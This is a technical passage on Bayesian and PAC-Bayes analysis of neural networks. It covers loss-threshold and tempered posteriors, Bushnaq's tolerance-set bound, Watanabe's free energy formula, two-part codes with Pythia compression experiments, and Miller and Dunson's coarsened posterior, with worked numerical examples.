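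In one of Zhang's examples, a medical trial tested whether a new treatment's success rate was above 0.2, the approximate rate for the standard treatment. The new treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients. The highest likelihood among rates above 0.2 is 91 times the highest among rates below or equal to it. If the likelihood is averaged evenly over the rates on each side, the ratio is about 274. Both methods favour the higher rate here, but the choice between them matters more for neural networks. Adding networks to a class can never lower its highest likelihood, so the first method does not penalise a large class that contains a network for every possible labelling. Averaging does penalise such a class, because most of its networks fit the observed labels badly.

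The evidence formula makes comparisons between sets well defined, but it also brings back part of the original problem. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data if w is exactly correct, so p(D | T) is the probability of the data if some network in T is exactly correct. The analyst could believe only the weaker threshold claim, that some network in T comes close. In the example, the stronger claim is false because the true chance is 0.8 and neither B nor C gives that probability.

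Bushnaq later used tolerance sets without a threshold on the loss. *From SLT to AIT* keeps each network's ordinary likelihood and considers the mass of networks that closely match a reference network.

### Thresholds on training loss

The threshold is also difficult to apply because nobody can observe expected loss. In the example, identifying the set {B, C} required knowing that the true chance was 0.8. If the chance had been 1/2, only A would have been within 0.05 nats of the truth. An analyst who does not know the true process cannot list the members of the set or calculate V(ε).

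Training loss is observable, but it depends on the data, so the analyst could not have chosen a set of networks with low training loss as the hypothesis class beforehand. Treating that set as a hypothesis class would use the data twice. For example, if an analyst restricts the earlier one-weight classifier to the settings that fit its two training examples and then calculates the evidence from the same two labels, the evidence is 1. The same procedure gives 1 for any other class that can fit those labels.

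A training-loss threshold works better as a replacement for the likelihood. Every network with a training loss of at most ε gets a weight of 1, and every other network gets 0. Multiplying the prior by these weights and renormalising gives the threshold posterior:

p(w | L(w) ≤ ε) = p(w)/V(ε) if L(w) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here, V(ε) is the prior mass of the networks whose training loss is at most ε. Conditioning on the data only removes the networks with higher loss, so the odds between any two that remain are still their prior odds.

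Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, use the zero-error case for image classifiers, with the same likelihood of 1 or 0 as Mingard and colleagues. If P(f) is the prior mass of all the weight vectors that compute a function f, and S is the training sample, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the sample. Suppose four functions have prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second and third fit. P(S) is then 0.45, and those two functions have posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

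The zero-error posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for someone who assumes that one of the functions produced every label without error. Whether other thresholds correspond to such an assumption depends on the kind of loss. More generally, analysts can replace the likelihood with a weight that falls as a chosen loss rises. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) defends this as a way to learn which parameter is best for a decision without assuming that a true parameter exists. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that the result is a Bayesian posterior only if the weight equals a likelihood up to a factor that depends only on the data. This holds if each network's weights, summed over all possible data sets, give the same total, because dividing by that total turns the weights into likelihoods.

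Thresholds on the number of classification errors pass this test. With four inputs and at most one error allowed, five of the 16 possible labellings are compatible with each function: its own labels and the four labellings that differ from them in one place. The analyst implicitly assumes that each of these five is equally likely. This is an odd model of noise because, with 1,000 labels and a limit of 100 errors, a function with no errors has the same likelihood as one with 100, but a function with 101 has zero likelihood. If each label were independently wrong with probability 0.1, the function with no errors would have a likelihood 9¹⁰⁰ times as high as the one with 100.

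A threshold on log-loss can define a posterior that no likelihood produces. Suppose a function passes if its average log-loss on four labels is at most 0.7 nats. A has a loss of 0.693 on any labels, so it passes on all 16 sequences, while B and C each pass only on the five sequences with at most one 0. To reproduce the threshold posterior, a likelihood would have to give each sequence the same probability under every function that passes on it and zero probability under every function that fails. B's five sequences would then have a total probability of 1 under B, and so also under A. That would leave no probability under A for the other 11 sequences, where the threshold posterior requires a positive one because A is the only function that passes.

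McAlinn and Takanashi call a distribution of this kind a decision posterior. It is a rule for choosing a network at random once the data are in, and it does not express beliefs about what generated the data. They derive such rules by trading off expected loss against KL divergence from a baseline distribution. If networks above the threshold have infinite loss and all others have zero loss, the best rule is the prior restricted to the networks that pass. McAlinn and Takanashi also warn that the normalising constant of a decision posterior is not evidence for a model, because multiplying the unnormalised posterior by a factor that depends on the data changes the constant but not the posterior. Here the constant is V(ε), so a larger prior mass of low-loss networks in one architecture is not automatically a Bayesian reason to prefer that architecture.

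In a large network, draws from the threshold posterior usually have close to the highest loss allowed. If the mass with excess loss below ε scales as ε⁵⁰ for small ε, only a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, of the mass within the threshold has less than half the permitted excess loss. A tempered posterior replaces the hard cut-off with a weight that falls gradually as the loss increases.

### A guarantee without a correct network

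A decision posterior still needs a justification, and PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") provides one without assuming that any network is correct. The theory bounds the difference between training loss and expected loss, with high probability over the choice of training data. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) gives such guarantees for any prior on any set of hypotheses, including a bound for networks drawn from the prior restricted to a set U. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) extends that bound from restricted priors to any posterior distribution.

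The loss on each example must be between 0 and 1, as it is when an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The n training examples must be independent draws from the same source as future examples, and the analyst must fix the prior before seeing them. Let P(U) be the prior mass of U. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set U with positive prior mass satisfies

average expected loss in U ≤ average training loss in U + √[(ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1)]

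Both averages weight the networks in U by the prior. Because the bound holds for all sets at once, the analyst can choose U after seeing the data, for example by taking all networks with a training loss of at most ε. The proof is short for sets:

1. Take one fixed network and let Δ be the absolute difference between its expected loss and its training loss. Large differences are so rare that the average of exp((2n − 1)Δ²) over all possible training sets is at most 4n.
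2. The prior does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average for the actual training set is at most 4n/δ.
3. The networks in U make up a share P(U) of the prior, so the average of exp((2n − 1)Δ²) within U is at most 4n/(δP(U)). Otherwise U alone would push the prior average above its limit.
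4. The function exp((2n − 1)Δ²) curves upward, so its value at the average Δ is no greater than its average value. Taking logarithms and then a square root gives the bound, with ln 4n in place of McAllester's slightly larger ln n + 2.

The true distribution enters only as the source of the examples. The networks in U can all be false, and p(M) can be zero.

The term ln(1/P(U)) makes the gap larger when P(U) is smaller. Suppose P(U) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and there are 60,000 training examples. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, so the numerator is 1,000 + 4.6 + 11.0 + 2, or about 1,018. Dividing by 119,999 and taking the square root gives a gap of 0.092. If every network in U fits the training data without error, a network drawn at random from U has an expected error rate of at most about 9%. Even if P(U) were 1, the gap would be 0.012.

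For functions with no training errors, Zhang and colleagues quote a tighter bound, also due to McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

A function with an error rate of r gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). If r is above the bound, this probability is less than δP(f). Adding up δP(f) over all functions gives at most δ, so the probability that some function gets every example right despite an error rate above its bound is at most δ. For P(f) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 60,000 examples, the bound is 1.7% instead of 9%, because it now shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

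Neither bound helps if the prior spreads probability evenly over all labellings. Under that prior, ln(1/P(U)) for the exact fits grows in proportion to n, so the gap in McAllester's bound stays at about 0.59 however large n becomes, and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The guarantee for U applies to a network drawn at random from U. Ordinary training produces one particular network, which could be worse than the average. A majority vote of the networks in U can also be worse than the average, but its error rate is at most twice the average, because the vote is wrong only on examples where at least half of the networks are wrong. In the example with a 9% bound, that limit is about 18%. In practice, voting usually helps, and McAllester left open whether one could prove a better guarantee for averaged predictions than for a random draw.

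For this bound, a loss threshold does almost as well as the best possible posterior. McAllester restricted the prior to a band of training losses of width 1/n, positioned to balance low training loss against prior mass. Under mild conditions, the bound for this restricted prior exceeds the lowest bound any posterior could achieve by at most 1/n plus the effect of an extra ln n under the square root. With 60,000 examples and a prior density of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at the chosen loss, the excess is about 0.0005.

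For a much smaller set, the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to ln(1/P(U)). The estimate for Pythia's neighbourhood, 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), makes this term about 830 million. A gap of 0.1 would then require about 41 billion independent examples. A loss that ranges from 0 to 10 nats must first be divided by 10, so this gap corresponds to 1 nat. A gap of 0.1 nats would require about 4 trillion examples. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so they do not each count as an example. The true requirement could be lower, since the Pythia figure is only a lower bound on the mass of a single neighbourhood.

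## How the best tolerance depends on the amount of data

Ordinary Bayesian updating needs no tolerance, but a tolerance helps work out how well the updated predictions will do. Bushnaq's September 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* uses one to derive a guarantee that holds whether or not any network is exactly correct. The best tolerance in that guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

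### A guarantee relative to any network

An analyst receives n inputs one at a time. For each input, the analyst predicts a yes-or-no label using the posterior from all earlier examples, then learns the true label. The prior is uniform over a cube in weight space, although the proof also works for a Gaussian. A random process produces the labels, but the inputs can come from any source and need not be independent.

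Choose any network w* in the class as a reference, and any tolerance ε. The tolerance set T contains all weights w for which

|log₂ p(y | x, w) − log₂ p(y | x, w*)| ≤ ε

for every possible input x and both labels y. Let V*(ε) be the prior mass of T. Then −log₂ V*(ε) is the number of bits needed to specify the reference network to within the tolerance, and

total expected log-loss ≤ −log₂ V*(ε) + nε + total expected log-loss of w*

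with all losses in bits. The proof has five steps:

1. The probabilities that the analyst gives to the n observed labels multiply to the evidence p(D). The total log-loss is therefore −log₂ p(D), which is the free energy in bits.
2. The evidence is an integral of the likelihood over the prior, and likelihoods are never negative. Restricting the integral to T can only make it smaller, so p(D) ≥ ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, integrated over T.
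3. Every network in T gives each observed label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. Its likelihood for all n labels is therefore at least 2^(−nε) × p(D | w*).
4. This lower limit is the same throughout T, so it comes outside the integral and leaves the prior mass of T. Hence p(D) ≥ V*(ε) × 2^(−nε) × p(D | w*).
5. Taking −log₂ of both sides, and averaging over the labels that the true process might produce, gives the bound.

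The proof uses the true process only in its last step. Before that, the inequality holds for every possible sequence of labels. The proof does not assume that the reference w* is exactly correct, or even accurate, although an inaccurate reference gives a useless bound. Since the inequality holds for every reference and every tolerance, the analyst can use whichever pair gives the lowest total.

In the class {A, B, C}, take B as the reference, with a tolerance of zero. Two of the four weight vectors compute B, so specifying it takes 1 bit. If the true probability of label 1 is 0.8, B has an expected loss of 732.0 bits on 1,000 labels, so the analyst's expected loss is at most 733.0 bits. Someone who knew the true probability would have an expected loss of 721.9 bits. The bound is 11.1 bits higher, 10.1 because no network in the class is exactly correct and 1 because the analyst did not know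 which network to use.

Bushnaq first proves the same result for computer programs, starting with a uniform prior over all programs of a fixed length. Limiting the programs' running time and memory may exclude the process that produced the data, which may need more of both. The reference is then any "efficient predictor", a program within the limits that approximates the true probabilities. Bushnaq notes that people can predict much of the world with feasible amounts of computing, but does not know why they can.

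### Choosing the tolerance

A smaller tolerance ε reduces nε, but specifying the reference network then takes more bits. Suppose it takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits, as the law for prior mass would suggest if m = 1 and the constant factor were 1. The overhead is the most that the analyst can expect to lose beyond the reference network's own loss. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the overhead is as follows.

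| Tolerance ε (bits) | Bits to specify the network | nε | Overhead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 664 | 10,000 | 10,664 |
| 0.001 | 997 | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| 0.00014 | 1,276 | 144 | 1,420 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,993 | 1 | 1,994 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2,990 | 0.001 | 2,990 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

The derivative of λ log₂(1/ε) + nε is zero when

ε = λ / (n ln 2)

or about 0.00014 bits here. At this tolerance, nε is always λ/ln 2, or 144 bits, however many examples there are. Ten times as much data makes the best tolerance ten times smaller and adds 332 bits to the overhead. The overhead per example falls from 0.0014 bits at a million examples to 0.0000024 at a billion.

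Tolerances that shrink at other rates do worse. At a billion examples, the best tolerance gives an overhead of about 2,400 bits, compared with 33,000 for a tolerance of 1/√n and 6,000 for 1/n². A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would leave an overhead of at least 0.01 bits per example, however many examples there are.

The last row of the table shows why giving exact matches zero prior mass does no harm. An exact match would take infinitely many bits to specify, but that precision gains nothing on a finite data set. The posterior does not depend on ε. If every network at distance ε from the reference lost ε extra bits per example, averaging over the whole prior would give an overhead of about 1,416 bits, only 5 fewer than the bound at the best single tolerance.

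The constant factor in the law for prior mass adds the same number of bits at every tolerance, so it does not affect which tolerance is best. But it can be far larger than the rest of the overhead. For example, the estimate of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M depended only weakly on the tolerance.

The guarantee also covers only the total, not each prediction. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) gives the example of a sequence whose second half is independent of its first. The analyst's prediction just after the midpoint can be poor even if predictions are good on average over the whole sequence.

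### The free energy when every network is wrong

For large n, Watanabe's formula gives the free energy, rather than an upper bound on it, as n L(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n nats plus a bounded remainder, where w₀ is a best weight vector in the class. The same restriction to a tolerance set gives these terms if closeness is measured on average over inputs rather than on every input.

Feder and colleagues prove an average version of the bound. They also restrict the integral to a tolerance set, but theirs contains the networks whose expected loss is within ε of the reference's. They then use the fact that the negative log of an average is at most the average of the negative logs. Their proof assumes that the class contains the true distribution, which serves as the reference. For a class that doesn't contain it, they propose using the best network in the class as the reference and leave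 the derivation to future work.

For independent examples, the same two steps are enough, because they involve only the difference in expected loss between each network and w₀. If V(ε) is the prior mass of the networks whose expected loss exceeds that of w₀ by at most ε, then

expected free energy ≤ n × (expected loss of w₀) + nε − ln V(ε)

Setting ε to 1/n makes the second term 1. By the law for prior mass, the third term is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant. The average free energy therefore cannot exceed Watanabe's formula by more than a constant, even if relatively finite variance fails. This agrees with Nagayasu and Watanabe's example of two equally good neurons, where the extra term, −μ√n, was negative.

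When no network is exactly correct, the term n L(w₀) combines the unavoidable randomness of the labels with the best network's divergence from the truth. For B, these are 0.500 and 0.007 nats per label. More data reduces neither, so the term grows in proportion to n.

The term λ ln n is the extra loss from not knowing in advance which weights are best. Here λ describes how fast the prior mass around the best network in the class shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. The tolerance is measured from that network rather than from the truth because no network in the class {A, B, C} is within 0.005 nats of the truth, so a tolerance set of that size around the truth would be empty.

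The term −(m − 1) ln ln n corrects for the extra mass where several low-loss regions cross. In the model that multiplies its two weights, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With a million examples, λ ln n is 6.9 nats and the correction subtracts 2.6. The remainder depends on the prior density near the best weights, the constant in the law for prior mass, and chance variation in the data. It stays bounded as n grows, but for a large network it could exceed the logarithmic terms at any realistic n.

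Watanabe also shows that after n examples, the averaged prediction's expected loss on the next example is about λ/n nats higher than the best network's. Adding up these differences from λ/1 to λ/n gives roughly λ ln n, which matches the total given by the free energy. The result requires the problem to be what Watanabe calls renormalizable, which means that near the best network, a network's excess expected loss is at least some fixed multiple of its KL divergence from the best network. Like relatively finite variance, this condition always holds if the class is regular or contains the truth.

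The Gaussians centred on an almost circular curve do not meet this condition. Their averaged prediction has an expected loss lower than that of the best single Gaussian by an amount proportional to n^(−2/3). A mixture of Gaussians can predict better than any one of them, and here the posterior narrows slowly enough for this advantage to outweigh the added loss from not knowing which Gaussian is best.

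An analyst can estimate the loss on new data without knowing the truth. To do so, they compute the variance of each training example's log-probability across the posterior, average these variances, and add the result to the training loss of the averaged prediction. Watanabe shows that this estimate is right on average, up to a smaller error, both for renormalizable problems and for the Gaussian counterexample.

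### Closeness on every input and closeness on average

The free energy formula assumes that all inputs come from one distribution, so networks only have to be close to the reference on average over that distribution. Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume this, so it would still apply if an animal classifier trained on outdoor pictures began to receive indoor ones. But it requires networks in the tolerance set to agree with the reference on every input they could receive, which usually takes more bits.

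The small network with two ReLU units shows how many more bits the reference can take to specify when more inputs are possible. The network's weights have a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and the reference is (0, 0), which always gives the label 1 a probability of 1/2. If the only possible input is x = 1, the networks within 0.01 bits of the reference have 26% of the prior mass, so the reference takes 2.0 bits to specify. If x = −1 is also possible, they have only 0.014% of the mass, and the reference takes 12.8 bits. The mass is smaller because some networks, such as those with two negative weights, match the reference at x = 1 but not at x = −1. If inputs can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only (0, 0) stays within the tolerance, so the reference takes infinitely many bits to specify.

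The bound therefore depends strongly on the set of possible inputs. *From SLT to AIT* suggests tightening it by leaving out inputs that the network will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness.

Suppose the first 1,000 inputs are all x = 1 and the rest are x = −1. After the first 1,000, the posterior still includes many networks with two negative weights, which may predict badly at x = −1. The bound limits the total expected excess over the reference to 12.8 bits plus nε, so the analyst must correct these errors fairly quickly. But the bound assumes that the analyst keeps updating on the true labels after the change. An analyst who stopped updating could make the same error on every later example.

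Requiring agreement on every input and label takes more bits than requiring a small KL divergence, even if the inputs never change. A small change in the weights usually changes log-probabilities in proportion to its size, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. For a regular model with d weights, V*(ε) therefore shrinks as ε^d, whereas V(ε) shrinks as ε^(d/2). The bound from V*(ε) has a logarithmic term of d ln n, twice the true value of (d/2) ln n.

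The revised text of *From SLT to AIT* leaves open how much larger −log₂ V*(ε) is than −log₂ V(ε) in real networks. Bushnaq also asks whether V*(ε) has a scaling exponent of its own for small ε, and whether the sampling methods that researchers use to estimate λ could measure it.

### Two-part codes

The bound can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the inputs and run the same learning algorithm. The sender encodes each label using the algorithm's current prediction, and both then update on that label. The total length of this "prequential" code is the total log-loss. The receiver ends up with the trained network without the sender transmitting any weights.

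*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the code must therefore contain a description of the network. The code's regret, meaning its excess length, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the distribution of trained weights that the algorithm produces on the given inputs, not the prior. Conversely, Bushnaq's bound limits the prediction loss in terms of a network's description length.

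In a two-part code, such as the one by Urdshals and colleagues, the sender instead describes a network first. Their construction has four steps:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions from the class, such that every distribution in the class is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. Each distribution on the list gets a code word whose length is minus the log of its share of weight space.
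3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and sends the code word for the nearest one on the list.
4. The sender encodes the data with that distribution.

With a tolerance proportional to 1/n, this code is longer than one based on the true distribution by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n nats, plus a bounded remainder. Because of sampling noise, even the best-fitting distribution diverges from the true one by about 1/n. A much smaller tolerance would lengthen the code words but shorten the encoded data by at most a bounded amount. If the tolerance were instead g/n, with g growing with n, the data would take about g more nats to encode, while the code word would be only about λ ln g nats shorter.

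The theorem assumes that the class contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, the excess over the ideal code also includes n times the best network's divergence from the true distribution. For B, this is about 7,000 nats over a million labels. The proof also assumes that examples are independent, but the words in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each block of text that fills the model's context window as one example, but they acknowledge that this does not account for abilities gained after the initial training.

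### Compressing Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ is related to how far one can compress real language models. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A rough volume argument suggests that the number of bits needed per weight is about

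(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted increase in loss.

Models with a higher estimated λ needed more distinct values. Over much of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Other loss tolerances gave curves of similar shape. When the team instead replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher estimated λ mostly tolerated less compression, though the curve for the 6.9-billion-weight model flattened late in training. Randomly removing attention heads, which are components of a transformer, gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

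The experiment supports a link between λ and compressibility but not the formula's numerical values. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as unrealistic for networks of this size. With λ = 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas storing a weight takes one bit even when it is rounded to one of only two values. The estimates also change with the sampling temperature, and the theoretically recommended setting was too unstable to use.

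Both λ and the number of values needed rose during training. Plotting the number of values against training time gave similar curves, so the straight lines could be partly due to training time rather than a direct link with λ. With more than 10,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.5 is also more than 5,000 times 1/n, so the experiment does not test the tolerance that the theorem recommends. The theorem does not cover how training finds the weights, and Levine calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

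### Networks and programs

The two-part code inspired the program Troiani and Murfet used to relate λ to Solomonoff's distribution over data. Their program draws weights from the prior by choosing a region of weight space at random and repeatedly choosing a smaller region inside it. Before it outputs the string at step t, the region is small enough that using its centre instead of the exact weights changes the log-probability of any string by at most 1/t² nats. These errors add up to less than π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the program runs, so its probabilities match the evidence to within a factor of about 5.2 (e^1.64).

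The width of the program's regions shrinks much faster than 1/n, but this does not make the code longer. In one of Troiani and Murfet's examples, two weights between 0 and 1 affect the output only through their sum. After a million steps, the regions are 2⁻³⁹ wide, and a two-part code with regions this small would need 78 bits to single one out. The program's output probability instead sums the contributions of the huge number of regions that fit the data, so the logarithmic term in the code length is only (1/2) log₂ n, or about 10 bits.

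For independent data that satisfy Watanabe's conditions, including relatively finite variance, the resulting upper bound on the Solomonoff code length is Watanabe's formula for the free energy plus a constant. If no network is exactly correct, this bound includes the best network's divergence from the truth for every example. The bound can then be very loose, because if the true process is computable, another program can use the true probabilities and avoid that divergence. In the class {A, B, C}, the gap between the bound and the actual code length would grow by about 0.007 nats per label.

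Bushnaq made two conjectures about the relation between networks and programs. The first is that a Bayesian learner using programs with limited time and memory predicts about as well as any network it has the resources to simulate. Its extra loss would be at most the bits needed to specify the network and describe the architecture, plus a small error per example. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true. Troiani and Murfet's theorem gives a similar result for programs without limits on time or memory.

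The second conjecture is that a Bayesian learner using networks predicts about as well as any program within the limits, with an extra loss equal to the program's length plus the length of a description of the computer that runs it. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing programming languages. Bushnaq thinks the second is false for architectures in general. A family of polynomials also satisfies the proof's definition of a network, but a uniform prior over polynomials probably behaves quite differently from one over programs.

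The second conjecture may hold for architectures that can simulate a general computer, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers but did not succeed. A short program should leave most of the weights free to take any value, just as it leaves room for padding in a string of fixed length. But unused weights can interfere with the calculation. A large negative bias (the constant added to a unit's input) can switch off an unused ReLU unit, but then that bias is no longer free. In Bushnaq's attempts, each bit of the program therefore took more than one bit to specify in the weights.

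## Tempered posteriors as averages over tolerances

Unlike a threshold posterior, a tempered posterior has no hard cut-off, and a network's weight falls gradually as its training loss rises:

p_β(w | D) ∝ p(w) × exp(−βnL(w))

Since exp(−nL(w)) is the likelihood, this is the prior times the β-th power of the likelihood. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 gives the prior. A posterior is called warm if β is below 1 and cold if β is above 1, because 1/β corresponds to temperature in a matching formula from statistical physics. Different research communities call the same construction a fractional or a power posterior, as Li and Luo (2026) note in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*.

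Another version of the tempered posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power β. For the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, the probabilities of A, B and C differ between the two versions.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary posterior | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood tempered, β = 1/2 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Likelihood and prior tempered, β = 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

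As β approaches 0, the tempered posterior approaches the prior if only the likelihood is tempered, and gives all hypotheses equal probability if the prior is tempered too. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power β divides its variance by β, so tempering both is the same as tempering only the likelihood under a wider prior (if β is below 1) or a narrower one (if β is above 1).

Changing the prior can also partly reproduce the effect of tempering. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that, in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, multiplying the prior variance by β gives the same posterior mean for the coefficients as raising the likelihood to the power β. The posterior uncertainty can differ.

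Li and Luo point out that if a model predicts numbers with Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², tempering the likelihood is the same as using ordinary Bayes with a noise variance of σ²/β. Tempering a classifier usually has no such equivalent. At β = 1/2, the tempered probabilities of the two labels add up to 1.41 for A, 1.37 for B and 1.26 for C. Multiplying them by a factor that depends only on the label can't bring all three totals to 1, so even for a single label, no likelihood gives the same posterior.

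### From thresholds to tempering

The link with thresholds comes from a short piece of calculus. Write 1[L ≤ ε] for a function that equals 1 if L is at most ε and 0 otherwise. For any loss L of zero or more,

exp(−βnL) = ∫ 1[L ≤ ε] × βn exp(−βnε) dε, integrated over ε from 0 to infinity

The integrand is zero for ε below L and βn exp(−βnε) from L onward, so the integral is exp(−βnL). Since βn exp(−βnε) is the density of an exponential distribution with mean 1/(βn), exp(−βnL) is the probability that a tolerance drawn from this distribution is at least L.

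Multiplying both sides by the prior turns each indicator into a threshold posterior, because p(w) × 1[L(w) ≤ ε] equals V(ε) × p(w | L(w) ≤ ε). Hence

p(w) exp(−βnL(w)) = ∫ p(w | L(w) ≤ ε) × V(ε) × βn exp(−βnε) dε

The tempered posterior is therefore a weighted average of threshold posteriors, in which a tolerance ε has a weight proportional to V(ε) exp(−βnε). In principle, one could sample from it as follows:

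1. Draw a network from the prior.
2. Draw a tolerance from the exponential distribution with mean 1/(βn).
3. Keep the network if its training loss is at most the tolerance, and otherwise start again.

At β = 1, the proportion of draws that survive is the evidence. This can be checked with the four labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, for which the training losses are 0.562 nats for B, 0.655 for C and 0.693 for A, and the random tolerance has a mean of 1/4.

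| Tolerance | Functions that pass | Chance of this tolerance | Prior mass V(ε) | Chance × mass | Weight | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.562 | none | 0.8945 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.562 to 0.655 | B | 0.0326 | 0.50 | 0.0163 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.655 to 0.693 | B, C | 0.0104 | 0.75 | 0.0078 | 0.09 | 2/3 |
| Above 0.693 | A, B, C | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.72 | 1/2 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.0866, which is the evidence. Averaging B's share with the weights gives 0.61, its ordinary posterior probability.

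### The tolerance in ordinary Bayes

For a large network, the scaling law for prior mass shows which losses dominate the average. Let ε now be the excess of the training loss over its minimum. Subtracting the minimum multiplies every network's weight by the same constant, so the posterior does not change. If V(ε) = ε^λ, the prior mass of networks with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The tempered posterior's density at that loss is proportional to

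ε^(λ−1) × exp(−βnε)

The first factor rises with ε because there are more networks with higher losses, and the second falls because those networks fit the data worse. The product is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(βn) and standard deviation √λ/(βn). With λ = 100, a million examples and β = 1, networks drawn from the posterior have an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. That average equals the best tolerance for Bushnaq's bound with the same λ and n, which was 0.00014 bits. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the average to 0.001 nats, the same as ordinary Bayes would give with 100,000 examples.

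When λ is large, the spread is small compared with the mean. Draws from the tempered posterior then have about the same losses as draws from a posterior with a hard threshold slightly above λ/(βn), because draws from a threshold posterior also cluster near the highest loss allowed.

Ordinary Bayes averages over tolerances, so it does not require an exact fit. The typical tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any value of p(M). It also shows that an average of threshold posteriors can be an ordinary Bayesian posterior even when some of those threshold posteriors do not correspond to any likelihood.

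But under ordinary Bayes, the tolerance shrinks at the same rate whether the best network is exactly correct or far from the truth. With a million labels and a true probability of 0.8, the mean of the random tolerance is a millionth of a nat, although even B is 0.007 nats from the truth. An analyst who is concerned about misspecification might prefer a tolerance that stops shrinking.

### Conditioning on data that are only close

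Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, propose such a tolerance. They suppose that one member of the class generated unobserved, idealised data, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of these. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the two datasets being identical, whereas their coarsened posterior conditions only on the two being close, meaning that the KL divergence between their empirical frequencies is below a tolerance R. Since the analyst rarely knows how much corruption to expect, Miller and Dunson give R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

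This gives a closeness claim a likelihood, which Bushnaq's loss threshold lacked. Each candidate network generates idealised data with known probabilities, so it also determines the probability that those data fall within R of the observed data. The analyst must still suppose that some network generated the idealised data exactly, but Miller and Dunson allow this to be a useful fiction.

With unlimited data, the idealised frequencies match the network's own probabilities, so closeness depends only on the network's divergence from the true distribution. A fixed tolerance then leads to the prior restricted to networks within that divergence. An exponential tolerance leads to

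prior × exp(−α × divergence from the true distribution)

for the same reason as before, because exp(−αd) is the probability that R exceeds d. The random tolerance also avoids a difficulty with the fixed one, which leaves nothing to condition on if every network's divergence from the truth exceeds it.

With finite data, the idealised frequencies also vary by chance. Their variance around the network's probabilities is of the order of 1/n, and the tolerance adds a variance of the order of 1/α. Both variations are approximately Gaussian, so their variances add. The result is close to a tempered posterior with

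β = 1/(1 + n/α)

The effective sample size is βn, or 1/(1/n + 1/α). It is close to n when n is much smaller than α, and it never exceeds α. The derivation assumes data with finitely many possible values, and its extension to continuous data is heuristic. Miller and Dunson obtain the same power for models that predict labels from inputs, the case that matters for neural networks.

### A coin that is almost fair

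Their simplest example is a coin that is either exactly fair or has an unknown chance of heads. The prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and, if the coin is not fair, treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors may shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. Near 1/2, a shift of s corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2s², which is 0.0008 nats here. The analyst therefore sets the mean tolerance 1/α to this value, so α = 1,250.

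After 100,000 tosses, the effective sample size is about 1,235. The two posteriors then give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

| Frequency of heads | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
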